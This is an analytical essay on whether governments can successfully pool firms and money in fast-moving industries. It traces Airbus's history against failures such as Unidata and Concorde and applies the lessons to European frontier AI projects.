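# Technology speed and state-led pooling: from Airbus and Unidata to frontier AI

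## The claim and the terms it uses

European governments have several times combined their money and firms to build a competitor to a dominant American company. Airbus, which France, West Germany and Britain began in the late 1960s, is the best-known success, and by 2019 it had overtaken Boeing as the largest aerospace company by revenue. Unidata, a consortium of French, Dutch and German computer makers, set out in 1973 to rival IBM and collapsed within two years. Quaero, a Franco-German search engine project, began in 2005 and ended in 2013. Alex Chalmers recounts these histories in Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) and offers an explanation that many writers on industrial policy share, which is that governments can pool money and firms successfully where products change slowly and cost a great deal to develop, but fail where products change fast and users gather around one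 supplier. European politicians now invoke Airbus when they plan for chips, cloud computing and artificial intelligence, so the explanation also implies a prediction about those plans.

Chalmers writes that governments tend to do better when they back firms in mature markets where "innovation takes place slowly and incrementally", and that this is "likely" why state-backed ventures have competed more easily with aerospace companies than with Silicon Valley. The Works in Progress newsletter gave his essay a blunter subtitle, "Why you can build a European airliner, but not a European Google". Chalmers also argues that because airlines often go bankrupt and bargain hard, an aircraft maker may need government support, through subsidies (Airbus) or military orders (Boeing), to sustain development that takes decades and costs billions.

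Most of the essay, though, credits Airbus's rise to other factors, including managers who asked airlines what they wanted and Boeing's long decline. Chalmers also lists three aircraft that failed commercially despite state backing: Concorde, the German-Dutch VFW-Fokker 614 and the Airbus A380. All three belong to the slow, expensive sector that is supposed to suit governments, so slow change can make success easier but is not enough to ensure it.

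Matthew Kilcoyne, in *Why the Airbus Model Won't Work for European Digital Policy*, makes a stronger case than Chalmers and examines the digital economy layer by layer. He concedes that chips come closest to aircraft, because they need heavy capital, long development and large scale. But chipmakers introduce a new manufacturing process every 18 to 24 months, while Boeing's 737 MAX still derives from a 1960s design. Cloud providers update their services continuously without changing the hardware, and software developers can rewrite and release code within minutes. Airbus took over two decades to reach stable profits. Kilcoyne calls that an eternity in digital markets, where leaders can rise or fall in months and one winner takes most of the market.

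Rapid turnover and winner-takes-most markets are separate obstacles, and a field may have either one without the other. They also partly offset each other. If leaders are overtaken within months, a latecomer gets a new chance with every product cycle, but if users stay with the leader because everyone else does, a latecomer can lose even with a better product.

An academic version of the argument is twenty years older and hardly mentions speed. In *National and European Champions* (2005), the economist Paul Seabright argued that aircraft making had suited public sponsorship because it has high fixed costs, unit costs that fall with volume, and products that differ from one another less than cars or precision instruments do. A newcomer to such an industry needs focus and commitment more than flexibility. The target is also easy to state: carry a given number of passengers a given distance,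 safely, at reasonable speed and on as little fuel as possible. Seabright thought that unlimited funding might even succeed there. His explanation relies on a clear target and economies of scale, and either could exist in a field where technology changes quickly.

Seabright knew of no rigorous evidence that politicians pick worse projects than private investors, but he argued that they are much slower to close failures, because closures hurt them politically. This reluctance may have helped Airbus through its early years, but it does harm where progress comes from replacing weak producers with strong ones. Seabright cites a study by Disney, Haskel and Heden, which found that better plants displacing worse ones accounted for half the growth in labour productivity in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992. Speed matters indirectly, because the faster a field moves, the sooner a wrong choice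 needs correcting.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the decades-long product timelines of 1960s aerospace with quarterly releases in AI, but still proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan combine their existing AI efforts in one company. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist and co-author of the proposal, called such a venture "both feasible and necessary" in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, 2025).

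Other researchers explain the record without relying on speed. Patricia Nouveau (2026), in *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, compared Airbus with Unidata, the cloud and data project Gaia-X and the satellite navigation system Galileo. She argues that cooperation went better when the partners lacked attractive alternatives and brought different skills, when governments could create demand by buying, and when each participant expected a fair return. Garcia Calvo and Hancké (2025), in *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?*, emphasize industrial structure and institutions, and their conditions for success include a critical mass of firms able to use the support. Either account might explain why Airbus worked and Unidata did not. The two ventures differed in their partners and customers as well as in the pace of their technology, so comparing them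 alone cannot isolate the effect of pace.

### Definitions

State-led pooling means that several governments, or one government and several firms, combine money, skills and orders in a single project that the state starts and largely backs. Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, is a clear example because the French, British and German governments agreed in 1967 to pay its entire development cost. A recent AI project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), fits the definition less clearly, because governments started it but companies account for most of the declared resources. The Élysée announced on 2 December 2026, in *L'Europe lance EFAI*, that seven governments and the European Commission would combine public computing capacity and private investment in this single AI laboratory. The first phase should mobilise more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle :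 sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, and private partners have pledged €800 million of support over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

A product generation is the period during which a producer can sell a design before a clearly better or cheaper one replaces it. Airbus brought the A320 into service in 1988, and the family is still in wide use, whereas a new chipmaking process has a successor within about two years. A product generation differs from the working life of a single machine, since an airline may keep flying a jet long after the manufacturer stops selling that type.

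In this debate, capital intensity is the amount of money a producer must commit before selling its first unit. Economists more often use the term for the ratio of capital to labour or output. The three governments expected the A300 to cost $532 million, which American Compass's *Airbus's Industrial Flight Plan* (2023) converts to about $4.7 billion in today's money. High entry costs favour a state project because few private rivals can afford to follow it. They justify public money only where private investors will not pay, as Chalmers argues about airliners. Where investors pay readily, a government has to match their spending.

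A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it or build on it. For example, a phone operating system with many users attracts app developers, and their apps attract more users. Airliners have weak network effects. Airbus gave the A319, A320 and A321 a common cockpit, which makes another Airbus more attractive to an airline that already flies one, but that airline gains little when a competitor buys the same jet.

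Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model stops being frontier AI when enough newer models surpass it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Developers train such a model by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, while a program gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The developer pays most of the training cost before release. Computing answers from the finished weights is called inference, and every request uses chip time and electricity. Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it. Such a model is called open-weight. Open source in the strict sense also requires the developer to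 share the training data and methods.

Open weights have no counterpart in aviation. A newcomer in 1965 could not simply copy a Boeing 707, as Tan and colleagues observe, but a newcomer to AI can start from weights that somebody else has paid to train. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. But serving many users still takes expensive computing, and a company that depends on published weights starts out behind the best models.

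### Pace and entry cost

The table sorts the main sectors by pace, meaning the length of a product generation, and by entry cost, meaning what a producer must spend before its first sale. The two can combine in four ways.

| | Cheap to enter | Expensive to enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | None of these sectors | Aircraft; launchers before reusable rockets |
| **Fast** | Search; cloud | Mainframes; chips; frontier AI |

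Some of these placements are debatable. A small team can build a first search engine, and a modest firm can rent out a few servers as a cloud service, but matching the leaders costs far more. An interviewee in AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed* says that no single European company can match the services, capacity and territorial coverage of a hyperscaler, one of the few firms that run cloud data centres on a global scale. If the measure is the cost of matching a hyperscaler, cloud belongs in the expensive column. Mainframes, the large central computers of the 1960s and 1970s, are in that column because a serious rival to IBM needed a whole range of compatible machines and the software for them.

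Training makes frontier AI expensive. Tan and colleagues put the cost of Boeing's 747 programme at $1–2 billion in the late 1960s, or roughly $10–20 billion today, and cite a 2024 forecast that the largest AI training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures are not directly comparable, because the cost of a training run covers only the computing for one model and leaves out much of the research before it. An AI developer also has to pay for training again with each new generation, while an aircraft maker can spread the cost of one development programme over decades of sales.

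Chips and frontier AI therefore share the fast and expensive cell. The claim in its usual form doesn't settle whether to pool there, because high cost is a reason to pool, a fast pace is a reason not to, and the claim includes no rule for weighing one against the other. Kilcoyne thinks pace decides the matter for chips, but he cites no pooled chip project as evidence. Unidata is the only venture in this cell that Chalmers discusses. He blames its collapse on the lack of a clear leader, on members who each pushed their own hardware and software, and on duplicated engineering. He does not list IBM's speed as a cause.

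### The test of success

A pooled project succeeds if customers who are free to buy something else choose its product, and if the product outlasts the subsidy that launched it. Orders that a government can arrange do not count as free choice. Air France was a state carrier when it ordered six A300s in 1971, so its order is weak evidence that the aircraft was good. Eastern Airlines was a private American company, but its 1977 agreement to take four on trial is also weak evidence, because it paid only one dollar. Repeated orders at commercial prices from airlines that could have bought from Boeing are much better evidence.

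Survival after the founding subsidy is a demanding condition. The VFW-Fokker 614 did not meet it, because the programme collapsed when state aid stopped in 1977. Airbus did, though it became profitable only in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after it was founded. A firm can meet the condition and still take public money for later products. Airbus took European aid for the A380 and A350 that the World Trade Organization ruled illegal, and Kilcoyne puts the amount at $22 billion.

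Commercial success is also narrower than value to society. Damien Neven and Seabright estimated in a 1995 simulation that Airbus would probably earn a comfortable return on the public investment, but that most of the gain would come out of Boeing's profits and consumers would benefit only modestly. For a research laboratory such as the European Future AI Initiative, the test of commercial success can apply only to products or companies that grow out of its work.

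Strategic autonomy, a government's ability to keep essential services running without a foreign supplier's consent, is a different test from commercial competitiveness, and Nouveau concludes that the two do not automatically reinforce each other.

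## Comparing a project's lag with the length of a product generation

One can test the claim that governments pool well in slow fields by comparing two lengths of time. Let G be the length of a product generation, and let L be the project's lag, the time from design freeze to delivery. The design freeze is the last point at which the project can change what it will build. If the frozen design equals the best product on sale at the time of the freeze, and rivals replace that product every G years, the project arrives about L/G generations behind them.

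The table gives L/G for three lags and three generation lengths. Airliners are closest to the 30-year column and chipmaking to the two-year column. The six-month column is hypothetical.

| Lag | 30-year generation | 2-year generation | 6-month generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.07 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 years | 0.23 | 3.5 | 14 |

The A300 entered service in 1974, seven years after the three governments' agreement. The lag between freezing its design and entering service was at most seven years, since the partners could still alter the design after 1967. If a design is frozen at a random point in a 30-year generation, the chance that a clearly better type appears within seven years is less than one in four. A chip project with a seven-year lag would arrive three and a half generations late.

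A long lag also leaves a producer less time to earn its money back. If a project freezes its design at the start of a 30-year generation and delivers seven years later, 23 years of sales remain. The $532 million that the governments expected the A300 to cost would then be about $23 million per year of sales, ignoring interest. If generations lasted ten years, only three years of sales would remain, and the figure would be about $177 million. Short generations therefore raise the cost per year of sales most where entry costs are high.

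L/G can overstate the handicap, because rivals have lags too. If both teams work from the same knowledge, but the rival takes five years and the pooled project seven, the project trails by two years of progress instead of seven. Designers can also aim beyond the best product on sale, which is easier when the target is as clear as Seabright thought it was for aircraft. But a project that starts behind its rivals has to add that initial gap to L/G.

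### The design freeze

A project's lag depends more on how late its design can still change than on its total length. A ten-year programme that revises its design every year and delivers each revision within a further year has a lag of about one year, while a three-year programme that fixes its whole design at the start has a lag of three years.

For *The Role of Design Freeze in Product Development*, Eger, Eckert and Clarkson (2005) interviewed designers and managers at eight German and three British engineering companies. They found that the parts of a complex product freeze at different times, and that those with long lead times often freeze first. In one car interior, the airbag had the longest lead time, so the designers had to define it within a few months of starting work, which fixed many of its connections to other parts. A product can therefore have a short lag on most of its parts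 and a long one on the part that is changing fastest.

Few design freezes are absolute. Eger and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the cost of a change rises tenfold with each later phase of the design process, so a change that costs €1,000 in one phase costs about €100,000 two phases later. In practice, the freeze is the date after which changes are too expensive to make. Pooling can bring that date forward. If governments sign an agreement that names the machine and divides the work among national firms, any later change reopens the negotiation, even when engineers could still make it cheaply.

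Companies in fast markets try to freeze their designs late. *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001) studied 29 completed internet software projects. The better projects had invested more in the overall architecture, got market feedback earlier, and had staff who had worked through several product generations. In the flexible process the paper describes, engineers begin detailed design before they have settled the concept, and they test a working system before they have finished its modules. This requires an architecture that separates the parts likely to change from the stable ones. The study found associations in a single industry, and software is unusually easy to alter. Builders of an aircraft wing or a chip factory have fewer ways to postpone a decision.

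### Falling costs

Where progress mainly lowers cost, the loss from a lag compounds. If the cost of a given performance falls r-fold each year, a product whose design froze L years ago costs r to the power L times as much as a current one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that reaches users two years after its design freeze would cost 13 × 13 = 169 times as much to run as a current rival of equal performance, and one that reaches them after six months would cost about 3.6 times as much.

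The figure of 169 applies only if the whole product stays as it was at the freeze. It does not apply to a computing centre that takes two years to build, because the centre's hardware can run newer models. The operator can install the latest open-weight model on opening day and lose only the part of the saving that came from better chips. If better chips cut the cost of use 1.5-fold each year, to take an invented figure, two-year-old hardware would cost 2.25 times as much to use as the newest. A consortium that builds computing capacity can therefore lose much less from a delay than one that trains a single model on the same timetable.

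### Measures of speed

Calculating L/G requires a value for G, and the common measures of speed can give very different values. The easiest method is to measure the time between releases, but producers decide what to call a release. The 737 MAX would count as a new product despite its old design, and quarterly AI releases would overstate AI's speed if each version improved little on the one before.

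Defining a generation by price decline avoids relying on product names, but the analyst still has to decide how large a fall makes a product "clearly cheaper". At a decline of 13-fold a year, prices halve about every three months and fall tenfold in about eleven. For a buyer who switches supplier to halve the bill, a generation therefore lasts about three months, and a project with a two-year lag is about seven generations behind. For a buyer who switches only for a tenfold saving, a generation lasts about eleven months, and the same project is about two generations behind. Price series for a fixed level of performance also miss new abilities that nobody could buy before.

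Another measure is how long a firm or product stays in first place. This bears directly on a latecomer's chances, but it mixes the speed of technology with market power, since a dominant firm can stay first through several generations of its own products. Leaders also lose their place in industries where technology changes slowly. Keun Lee's *Economics of technological leapfrogging* (2019) cites case studies of changes in industrial leadership in steel, wine and mid-sized jets as well as mobile phones, cameras and memory chips.

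Technology cycle time, the average age of the earlier patents that new patents cite, measures how quickly knowledge is renewed, rather than products. If inventors in a field mostly cite recent patents, older work has probably lost its relevance. *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress* (Kayal, 1999) used the median age of the cited patents, with data on about 62,200 American semiconductor patents and 3,931 superconductor patents, and compared the results with specialists' opinions. Specialists thought that work on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had sped up after a breakthrough in 1986, and the cycle time shortened from 1987. But in the mid-1970s the two fields had about the same cycle time, even though specialists thought superconductors were progressing much more slowly.

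Kayal also found that cycle times vary widely between countries within a single field. For semiconductor patents from 1989 to 1994, the average was 3.7 years for South Korea, 4.1 for Taiwan, 5.5 for the United States and 6.3 for Germany. A country's figure therefore depends on what its inventors work on and how they work, as well as on how fast the field moves. Kayal adds that many inventions cannot be patented, that patents differ greatly in quality, and that the share of inventions patented varies between industries.

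Cycle time is not a direct substitute for G. American semiconductor inventors were citing patents more than five years old, although the industry's generations last about two years. Cycle times also vary less between fields than product generations do. Lee (2024), in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*, divides each field's cycle time by the average for all patents. Among the ten fields in which South Koreans obtained the most American patents from 2013 to 2017, the result ranges from 0.68 for one branch of communications to 1.08 for measuring and testing. The longest cycle time is therefore only about 1.6 times the shortest, whereas a 30-year airliner generation is fifteen times as long as a two-year chip generation.

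### The case for short cycles

Keun Lee of Seoul National University argues that countries trying to catch up with richer ones should favor fields with short technology cycles, whereas L/G suggests that a latecomer should avoid them. In a long-cycle field such as pharmaceuticals, old knowledge stays useful, so a newcomer must master decades of work that established firms already know and often own. Much of the knowledge in a short-cycle field such as semiconductors soon goes out of date. Lee (2013), in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, argues that newcomers there face lower entry barriers, clash less often with existing patents and pay less in royalties. New openings also come more often, and established firms may hesitate to take them because a new technology usually performs badly at first and would replace equipment that still earns money.

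L/G measures how late a product arrives relative to the length of a generation, while Lee's argument concerns how much an entrant must know before it can begin. Both can apply to the same field. A field with two-year generations offers about ten openings over twenty years, compared with one in a field with 20-year generations, but a project can use an opening only if it delivers before the next generation replaces its product. Short generations therefore favour entrants whose lag is shorter than a generation.

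Rapid change also cuts learning short, as Lee and other researchers on catch-up recognise. A firm still mastering one generation has to start again on the next, and what it has learned loses value along with the leader's knowledge. The leader also keeps its legal defences when cycles are short. Lee reports that, in a field he classes as short-cycle, the US International Trade Commission banned imports of Samsung's chips for infringing Texas Instruments' patents.

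The main evidence comes from American patents granted to South Korean and Taiwanese inventors. Park and Lee (2006), in *Linking the technological regime to the technological catch-up*, compared patent classes to see where the two economies caught up. They found that catch-up was more likely in classes with a shorter technology cycle and a larger initial stock of knowledge. Where catch-up occurred, its speed varied with two other conditions, how easily inventors could protect their inventions and how easily newcomers could get the necessary knowledge.

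Lee's later work followed whole economies over time. In the mid-1980s, cycle times in South Korea and Taiwan were about 5 per cent longer than the world average. By around 2000 they were about 22 per cent shorter, and the two economies' incomes were catching up fastest during this period. Their cycle times then lengthened as their firms moved into fields such as biotechnology, and China followed the same course about ten years later. Lee also compared firms, and found that South Korean companies specialised in shorter-cycle technologies than American ones and that this was associated with higher profits.

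Shorter technology cycles went with faster growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, but with slower growth in high-income countries and in other middle-income countries. Moving into fields with short cycles was evidently not enough by itself. The effect of cycle time is also hard to separate from that of electronics. South Korea's three largest patent classes in the early 2000s all concerned integrated circuits, and a worldwide boom in electronics would produce much the same pattern.

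A further difficulty is that the cycle-time criterion comes from hindsight. Lee says South Korean planners never used it. They kept asking which industries would emerge next, and those industries tended to have short cycles. In *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, the final part of his book on the subject, Lee (2013) asks whether a single variable can explain so complex a process, and he allows that latecomers may have other routes. His later comparison of 32 economies, *National Innovation Systems and Alternative Pathways for Latecomers* (2024), puts Ireland, Spain, India and Russia in a separate group that was catching up along a more balanced path.

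Recent evidence from another industry is consistent with Lee's. Yan's (2026) master's thesis at Lund University, *Legacy Knowledge, Technology Cycle Time, and Regional Catch-Up*, used international patent data from 2000 to 2024 to compare 22 car-making clusters in China with 57 in Europe. Clusters with shorter cycles and less dependence on older knowledge produced more electric-vehicle innovation, and the association was stronger in China. The design cannot rule out that strong innovators shorten their own cycle times by citing recent work.

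### What the entrants already knew

Lee limits his advice to "qualified latecomers", those that already have some technical ability. He thinks many firms in developing countries do not qualify because they do no research at all, and a research subsidy does little for a firm that cannot carry out research. South Korean firms spent years learning before they competed at the frontier. LG Electronics licensed foreign know-how in 1969, first reported research spending in 1976 and applied for patents in 1978. Latecomers continued to learn from the leaders' knowledge after that, though it may have dated quickly. In a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Albert Hu and Adam Jaffe found that South Korean patents were much more likely to cite Japanese patents than American ones, while Taiwanese inventors drew evenly on both countries.

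The choice of starting point mattered as much as the choice of field. According to Lee's *Making a Technological Catch-up* (2005), the South Korean government wanted firms entering the memory chip industry in the early 1980s to start with chips that stored about 1,000 bits. Samsung skipped several sizes and started with chips of about 64,000 bits, just as the world industry was moving to them. The government's plan would have put the firms several generations further behind. Samsung still lost money on memory chips for seven years, and the other companies in its group covered the losses.

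South Korea also pooled effort successfully in a fast field. In 1989 the government set up a consortium of 17 companies, public laboratories and universities to develop high-definition television. Japanese firms led with an analogue system, and the South Koreans had been leaning towards it. In 1990 the American company General Instrument demonstrated a digital system, and the consortium switched to digital. The United States had not yet chosen a standard, so the consortium assigned each candidate to a different company and developed them at the same time. Once the standard was settled, South Korean firms were the first to produce sets that met it.

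That consortium kept its design open until it knew the target, which meant developing some versions that it would never sell. Its members could also follow the change. Samsung had opened a research laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, in 1989, and LG bought 15 per cent of Zenith, an American company with digital television expertise, in 1990.

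## Aircraft: how long generations and high entry costs rewarded public money

A company that launches a new airliner spends billions before it delivers the first one, then sells the early aircraft for less than they cost to build. It recovers the money only if it can keep selling much the same design for many years. Airliner generations are long enough to allow that, and European governments covered Airbus's years of losses.

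### Why a new airliner maker loses money

Boeing spent more than $15 billion and almost eight years on the 787 before delivering the first one, according to ITIF (2018), an American technology-policy think tank. If an aircraft fails commercially, its maker loses most of what it spent, because the design work and tools are worth little to anyone else.

Regulators must also certify a new type as safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. According to Airbus' *Our History*, the A300 first flew in October 1972 and received its French and German certificates in March 1974. The partners therefore paid for 17 months of testing without delivering an aircraft. Certification also makes later changes slow and expensive, which is one reason airliner generations are long.

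Production then brings further losses, because workers and suppliers are slow at first and improve with practice. On a learning curve, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of building one more aircraft to a fixed share of its previous level, called the progress ratio. The nth aircraft costs n^b times as much as the first, where b is the base-2 logarithm of the progress ratio. At a ratio of 80 per cent, b is about −0.32, so the hundredth aircraft costs about 23 per cent as much as the first (100^−0.32 ≈ 0.23).

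| Aircraft built | Cost of the latest (first = 100) | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 48 | 63 |
| 100 | 23 | 33 |
| 300 | 16 | 23 |

If an aircraft maker charges every customer what the hundredth aircraft costs to build, it loses money on each of the first 99. These losses add up to about ten times the cost of building the first aircraft. Profits on later sales offset them only by about the 320th aircraft, and the maker has still recovered none of its development cost. A higher price would let it break even sooner, but an established rival whose costs have already fallen can undercut the maker.

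Estimates of the progress ratio vary. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) reproduces a US Commerce Department calculation, made with Douglas Aircraft, in which the ratio rises from 71 per cent for the first ten aircraft to 81 per cent beyond the fiftieth. The paper's own model assumes slower learning, equivalent to a ratio of 87 per cent, so the hundredth aircraft costs 40 per cent as much as the first. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) cites research by Lanier Benkard on the Lockheed L-1011, in which learning was practically complete after about 80 aircraft. If that holds generally, a newcomer can catch up with an established maker's learning sooner than the formula implies, but it still has to sell about 80 aircraft to do so.

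These early sales are difficult because airlines prefer compatible aircraft, which let pilots, mechanics and spare parts serve the whole fleet, and usually buy dozens at once. Baldwin and Krugman assume that an airline negotiates only once for each model, so a newcomer that loses a contract may wait many years for another chance. Because most airlines in the 1960s already flew American aircraft, Roger Béteille, the engineer who led the A300 programme, made English its working language and avoided metric measurements.

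The learning curve also gave Europeans a reason to pool. French and British firms were planning several similar wide-bodied aircraft in the 1960s, and none would have sold enough to cover its costs. On an 80 per cent curve, three firms that each build 100 aircraft pay about 40 per cent more per aircraft than one firm that builds 300, and together they pay for development three times. Airbus could make these savings only if the partners didn't duplicate each other's work. Felix Kracht, its production director, wanted each task done "once, and in a single place", so the British made the wings, the Germans made most of the fuselage, and the French made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse.

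### What launch aid changed

American Compass describes launch aid as a development loan, at better rates than commercial lenders offered, that the companies repaid through a royalty on each aircraft sold. If few aircraft sold, the companies repaid little. Gellman Research Associates' *An Economic and Financial Review of Airbus Industrie* (1990) put the governments' share of development funding at almost 75 per cent and their total payments by then at $8.2 billion. At commercial interest rates, the support would have been worth $25.9 billion. The US Commerce Department commissioned the review during a trade dispute, and the estimates rely partly on confidential sources because Airbus published few accounts.

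Launch aid shifted the risk of a failed design to taxpayers but did not cover all the losses on early production. Gellman Research Associates estimated that the A300 programme lost large sums even with this aid, and that governments covered part of the losses with production subsidies and new share capital. Airbus sold its aircraft in dollars while its partners paid most of their costs in European currencies, so the West German government also gave the West German partner an exchange-rate guarantee.

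Private investors would probably not have financed Airbus. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* notes that none was ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing. Gellman Research Associates calculated that no Airbus programme up to 1990 would have repaid its investors at an interest rate of 8.7 per cent, roughly what European companies paid to borrow. The governments could accept a low return and wait a long time for it, which private lenders would not do.

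Subsidies also affected prices. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit direct aid to 33 per cent of an aircraft's development cost, and Airbus had to repay loans with each aircraft it delivered instead of postponing repayment. Irwin and Pavcnik found that Airbus's and Boeing's prices were about 3.7 per cent higher after the agreement than before, allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend. That increase is consistent with a 5 per cent rise in production costs. But the comparison cannot separate the agreement's effect from the effects of other changes in the early 1990s.

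### From the A300 to the A320

Airbus delivered 57 A300s in the aircraft's first five years, from 1974 to 1978, while McDonnell Douglas delivered 212 DC-10s in that type's first five years. On an 80 per cent learning curve, where unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, the 57th aircraft costs 27 per cent as much as the first and the 212th costs 18 per cent. If the first aircraft of each type had cost the same to build, the 57th A300 would have cost about half as much again as the 212th DC-10.

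For 18 months from December 1975, Airbus sold almost nothing. Unsold aircraft accumulated in Toulouse, and production fell to one every two months. Some people wanted to stop the line, but the managers refused because they thought that would finish the company. Thai Airways ordered two aircraft in May 1977, and Eastern Airlines took four on trial the same year. The consortium's orders rose from 57 to 97 during 1977, according to Burigana's *L’Europe, s’envolera-t-elle?*, a history based on British and French government archives.

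Deliveries rose to 46 in 1982, then fell to 21 in 1983. Boeing's competing 767 was in its first full year, and recession had led airlines to cancel orders. Losses grew throughout, from $90 million in 1980 to $400 million in 1984. They totaled about $1 billion over the five years, on sales of $9.3 billion.

Airbus then had to choose between a small short-range aircraft, the A320, and a large long-range one. Béteille preferred the A320, partly because it would fly more often and sell in larger numbers, so engineers would learn faster and could correct mistakes more cheaply. Air France announced in June 1981 that it would buy 25, but the partners did not launch the programme until March 1984. Recession and the deregulation of American airlines complicated the decision, and the partners spent a long time negotiating over funding and shares of the work. The delay of almost three years, longer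 than a generation in chipmaking, did little lasting harm because airlines still needed to replace their old Boeing 727s and DC-9s when the A320 entered service in 1988.

The A320's computerised controls let Airbus extend the family's common cockpit to the long-range A330 and A340, so airlines could move pilots between short and long routes with little retraining. By the end of 1990 the company had received 1,700 firm orders for its whole range, up from about 900 two years earlier.

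Airbus reported its first operating profit for 1990, twenty years after the partners had formally created the consortium. Operating profit rose to $300 million in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Problems Threaten Airbus Jet* (1992), but the French partner was short of cash, and the German and British partners were restructuring. As a French partnership, the consortium didn't have to publish its results, and it negotiated the price of each part with its owners, so its own profits were poor evidence of whether the partners were making money. A partner first disclosed net profits in 1997, reporting DM854.6 million for 1995 and DM707.3 million for 1996, according to Business Standard's *Airbus Profits* (1997). These figures fit Chalmers's view that Airbus became profitable in the mid-1990s.

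### Who gained from Airbus's entry

Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between Airbus's A300 and Boeing's 767. In their model, each company pays $1.5 billion to enter, and its unit costs then fall as it builds more aircraft, until a new generation makes both models obsolete in 1998. Airbus pays in 1974 but makes no significant sales until 1979, by which time interest at 5 per cent has raised its entry cost to $1.9 billion. Baldwin and Krugman adjusted the unknown values until the model reproduced 1984 prices and market shares, then ran it again without Airbus.

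With Airbus in the market, the model gave sales of 398 A300s and 573 Boeing 767s. The A300 lost $1.47 billion in 1974 dollars, while Boeing earned $1.02 billion. In the model without Airbus, Boeing charged 35 to 40 per cent more and earned $6.3 billion. The table shows the effect of Airbus's entry, assuming a 5 per cent annual discount rate and that airlines would otherwise have waited for the 767.

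| Billions of 1974 dollars | Gain to buyers | Cost to taxpayers or Boeing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |
| Total | 5.54 | 6.75 | −1.21 |

Whether Europe gains or loses depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It gains about $0.6 billion if the discount rate is 3 per cent and loses about $0.9 billion if the rate is 10 per cent. If airlines respond less to price than in the main version of the model, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain almost $2 billion. The finding that the United States lost is firmer, because it held at every combination of discount rate and price response tested.

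Two economists published objections alongside the study. Richard Harris wrote that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the size of the subsidy from the model instead of measuring it, and had treated Boeing as unsubsidised despite its military contracts. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a rival to the 767 if Airbus had not, in which case airline customers would have gained less from Airbus's entry than the model implies. She also argued that lessons from one aircraft carry over to the next, so a loss on the A300 does not show that Airbus as a whole was a bad investment.

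Neven and Seabright's 1995 simulation, which found a comfortable return on the public money, is consistent with Mann's last point. They expected consumers to gain little because two producers each build fewer aircraft and so miss some economies of scale, and because Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas, which might otherwise have remained a competitor. Ten years later, Seabright concluded that subsidising aircraft makers might make sense for Europe but was self-defeating for the world. In 1990, Gellman Research Associates made the most pessimistic forecast, that the A320 and A321 programme would lose $4.9 billion by 2008 before interest. That was probably too gloomy, since the A320 family became the best-selling airliner family.

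Irwin and Pavcnik used actual prices, sales and characteristics of wide-bodied aircraft from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how readily airlines switched between types. They then calculated profit margins by assuming that each firm sets its prices to maximise profit. A 1 per cent price rise reduced an aircraft's market share by about 2.9 per cent in the early 1970s and by 7.8 per cent in the late 1990s. Margins fell from 36 to 15 per cent of the price over the same period, before any allowance for learning. Competition had therefore become stronger even though Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had left the market, which suggests that buyers gained more than Neven and Seabright expected. The estimates do not show how much of this was due to Airbus, because airlines could also choose from a growing stock of used aircraft.

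### Concorde, the VFW-Fokker 614 and the A380

The three failed aircraft that Chalmers lists had the same advantages as the A300, state money and long product generations. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in 1962. Its development cost £16 billion in today's money, about ten times as much as the Boeing 727's, and a return ticket cost more than £10,000. The 614, a small German-Dutch jet, was meant for regional routes where airlines preferred cheaper propeller aircraft. Baldwin and Krugman's delivery figures show no more than 14 sales of either Concorde or the 614 by the end of 1984. On an 80 per cent learning curve, the fourteenth aircraft costs 43 per cent as much as the first, so neither maker built enough to benefit from learning. Dassault delivered only ten of its Mercure, a French airliner in which the state had an 80 per cent share.

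The A380 is a harder case, because it came from an experienced company that had been discussing it with airlines since 1991. In 2001 Irwin and Pavcnik used their demand estimates to forecast its sales. They predicted sales of one a year at the full list price and 38 a year at a 20 per cent discount, or 760 over twenty years. They thought these sales would probably cover the development cost, then estimated at $12 billion. They also expected the A380 to take more sales from Airbus's own A330 and A340 than from the Boeing 747.

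Airbus had said it needed to sell 250 A380s to break even. It sold 251, by Kilcoyne's count, but development had cost $25 billion and the company never came close to recovering it. Sales were only a third of what the two economists had predicted. When Airbus committed to the A380, airlines were enthusiastic about collecting passengers at large hub airports and flying them onward in very big aircraft. By the time it entered service in 2007, more passengers were paying extra to fly direct.

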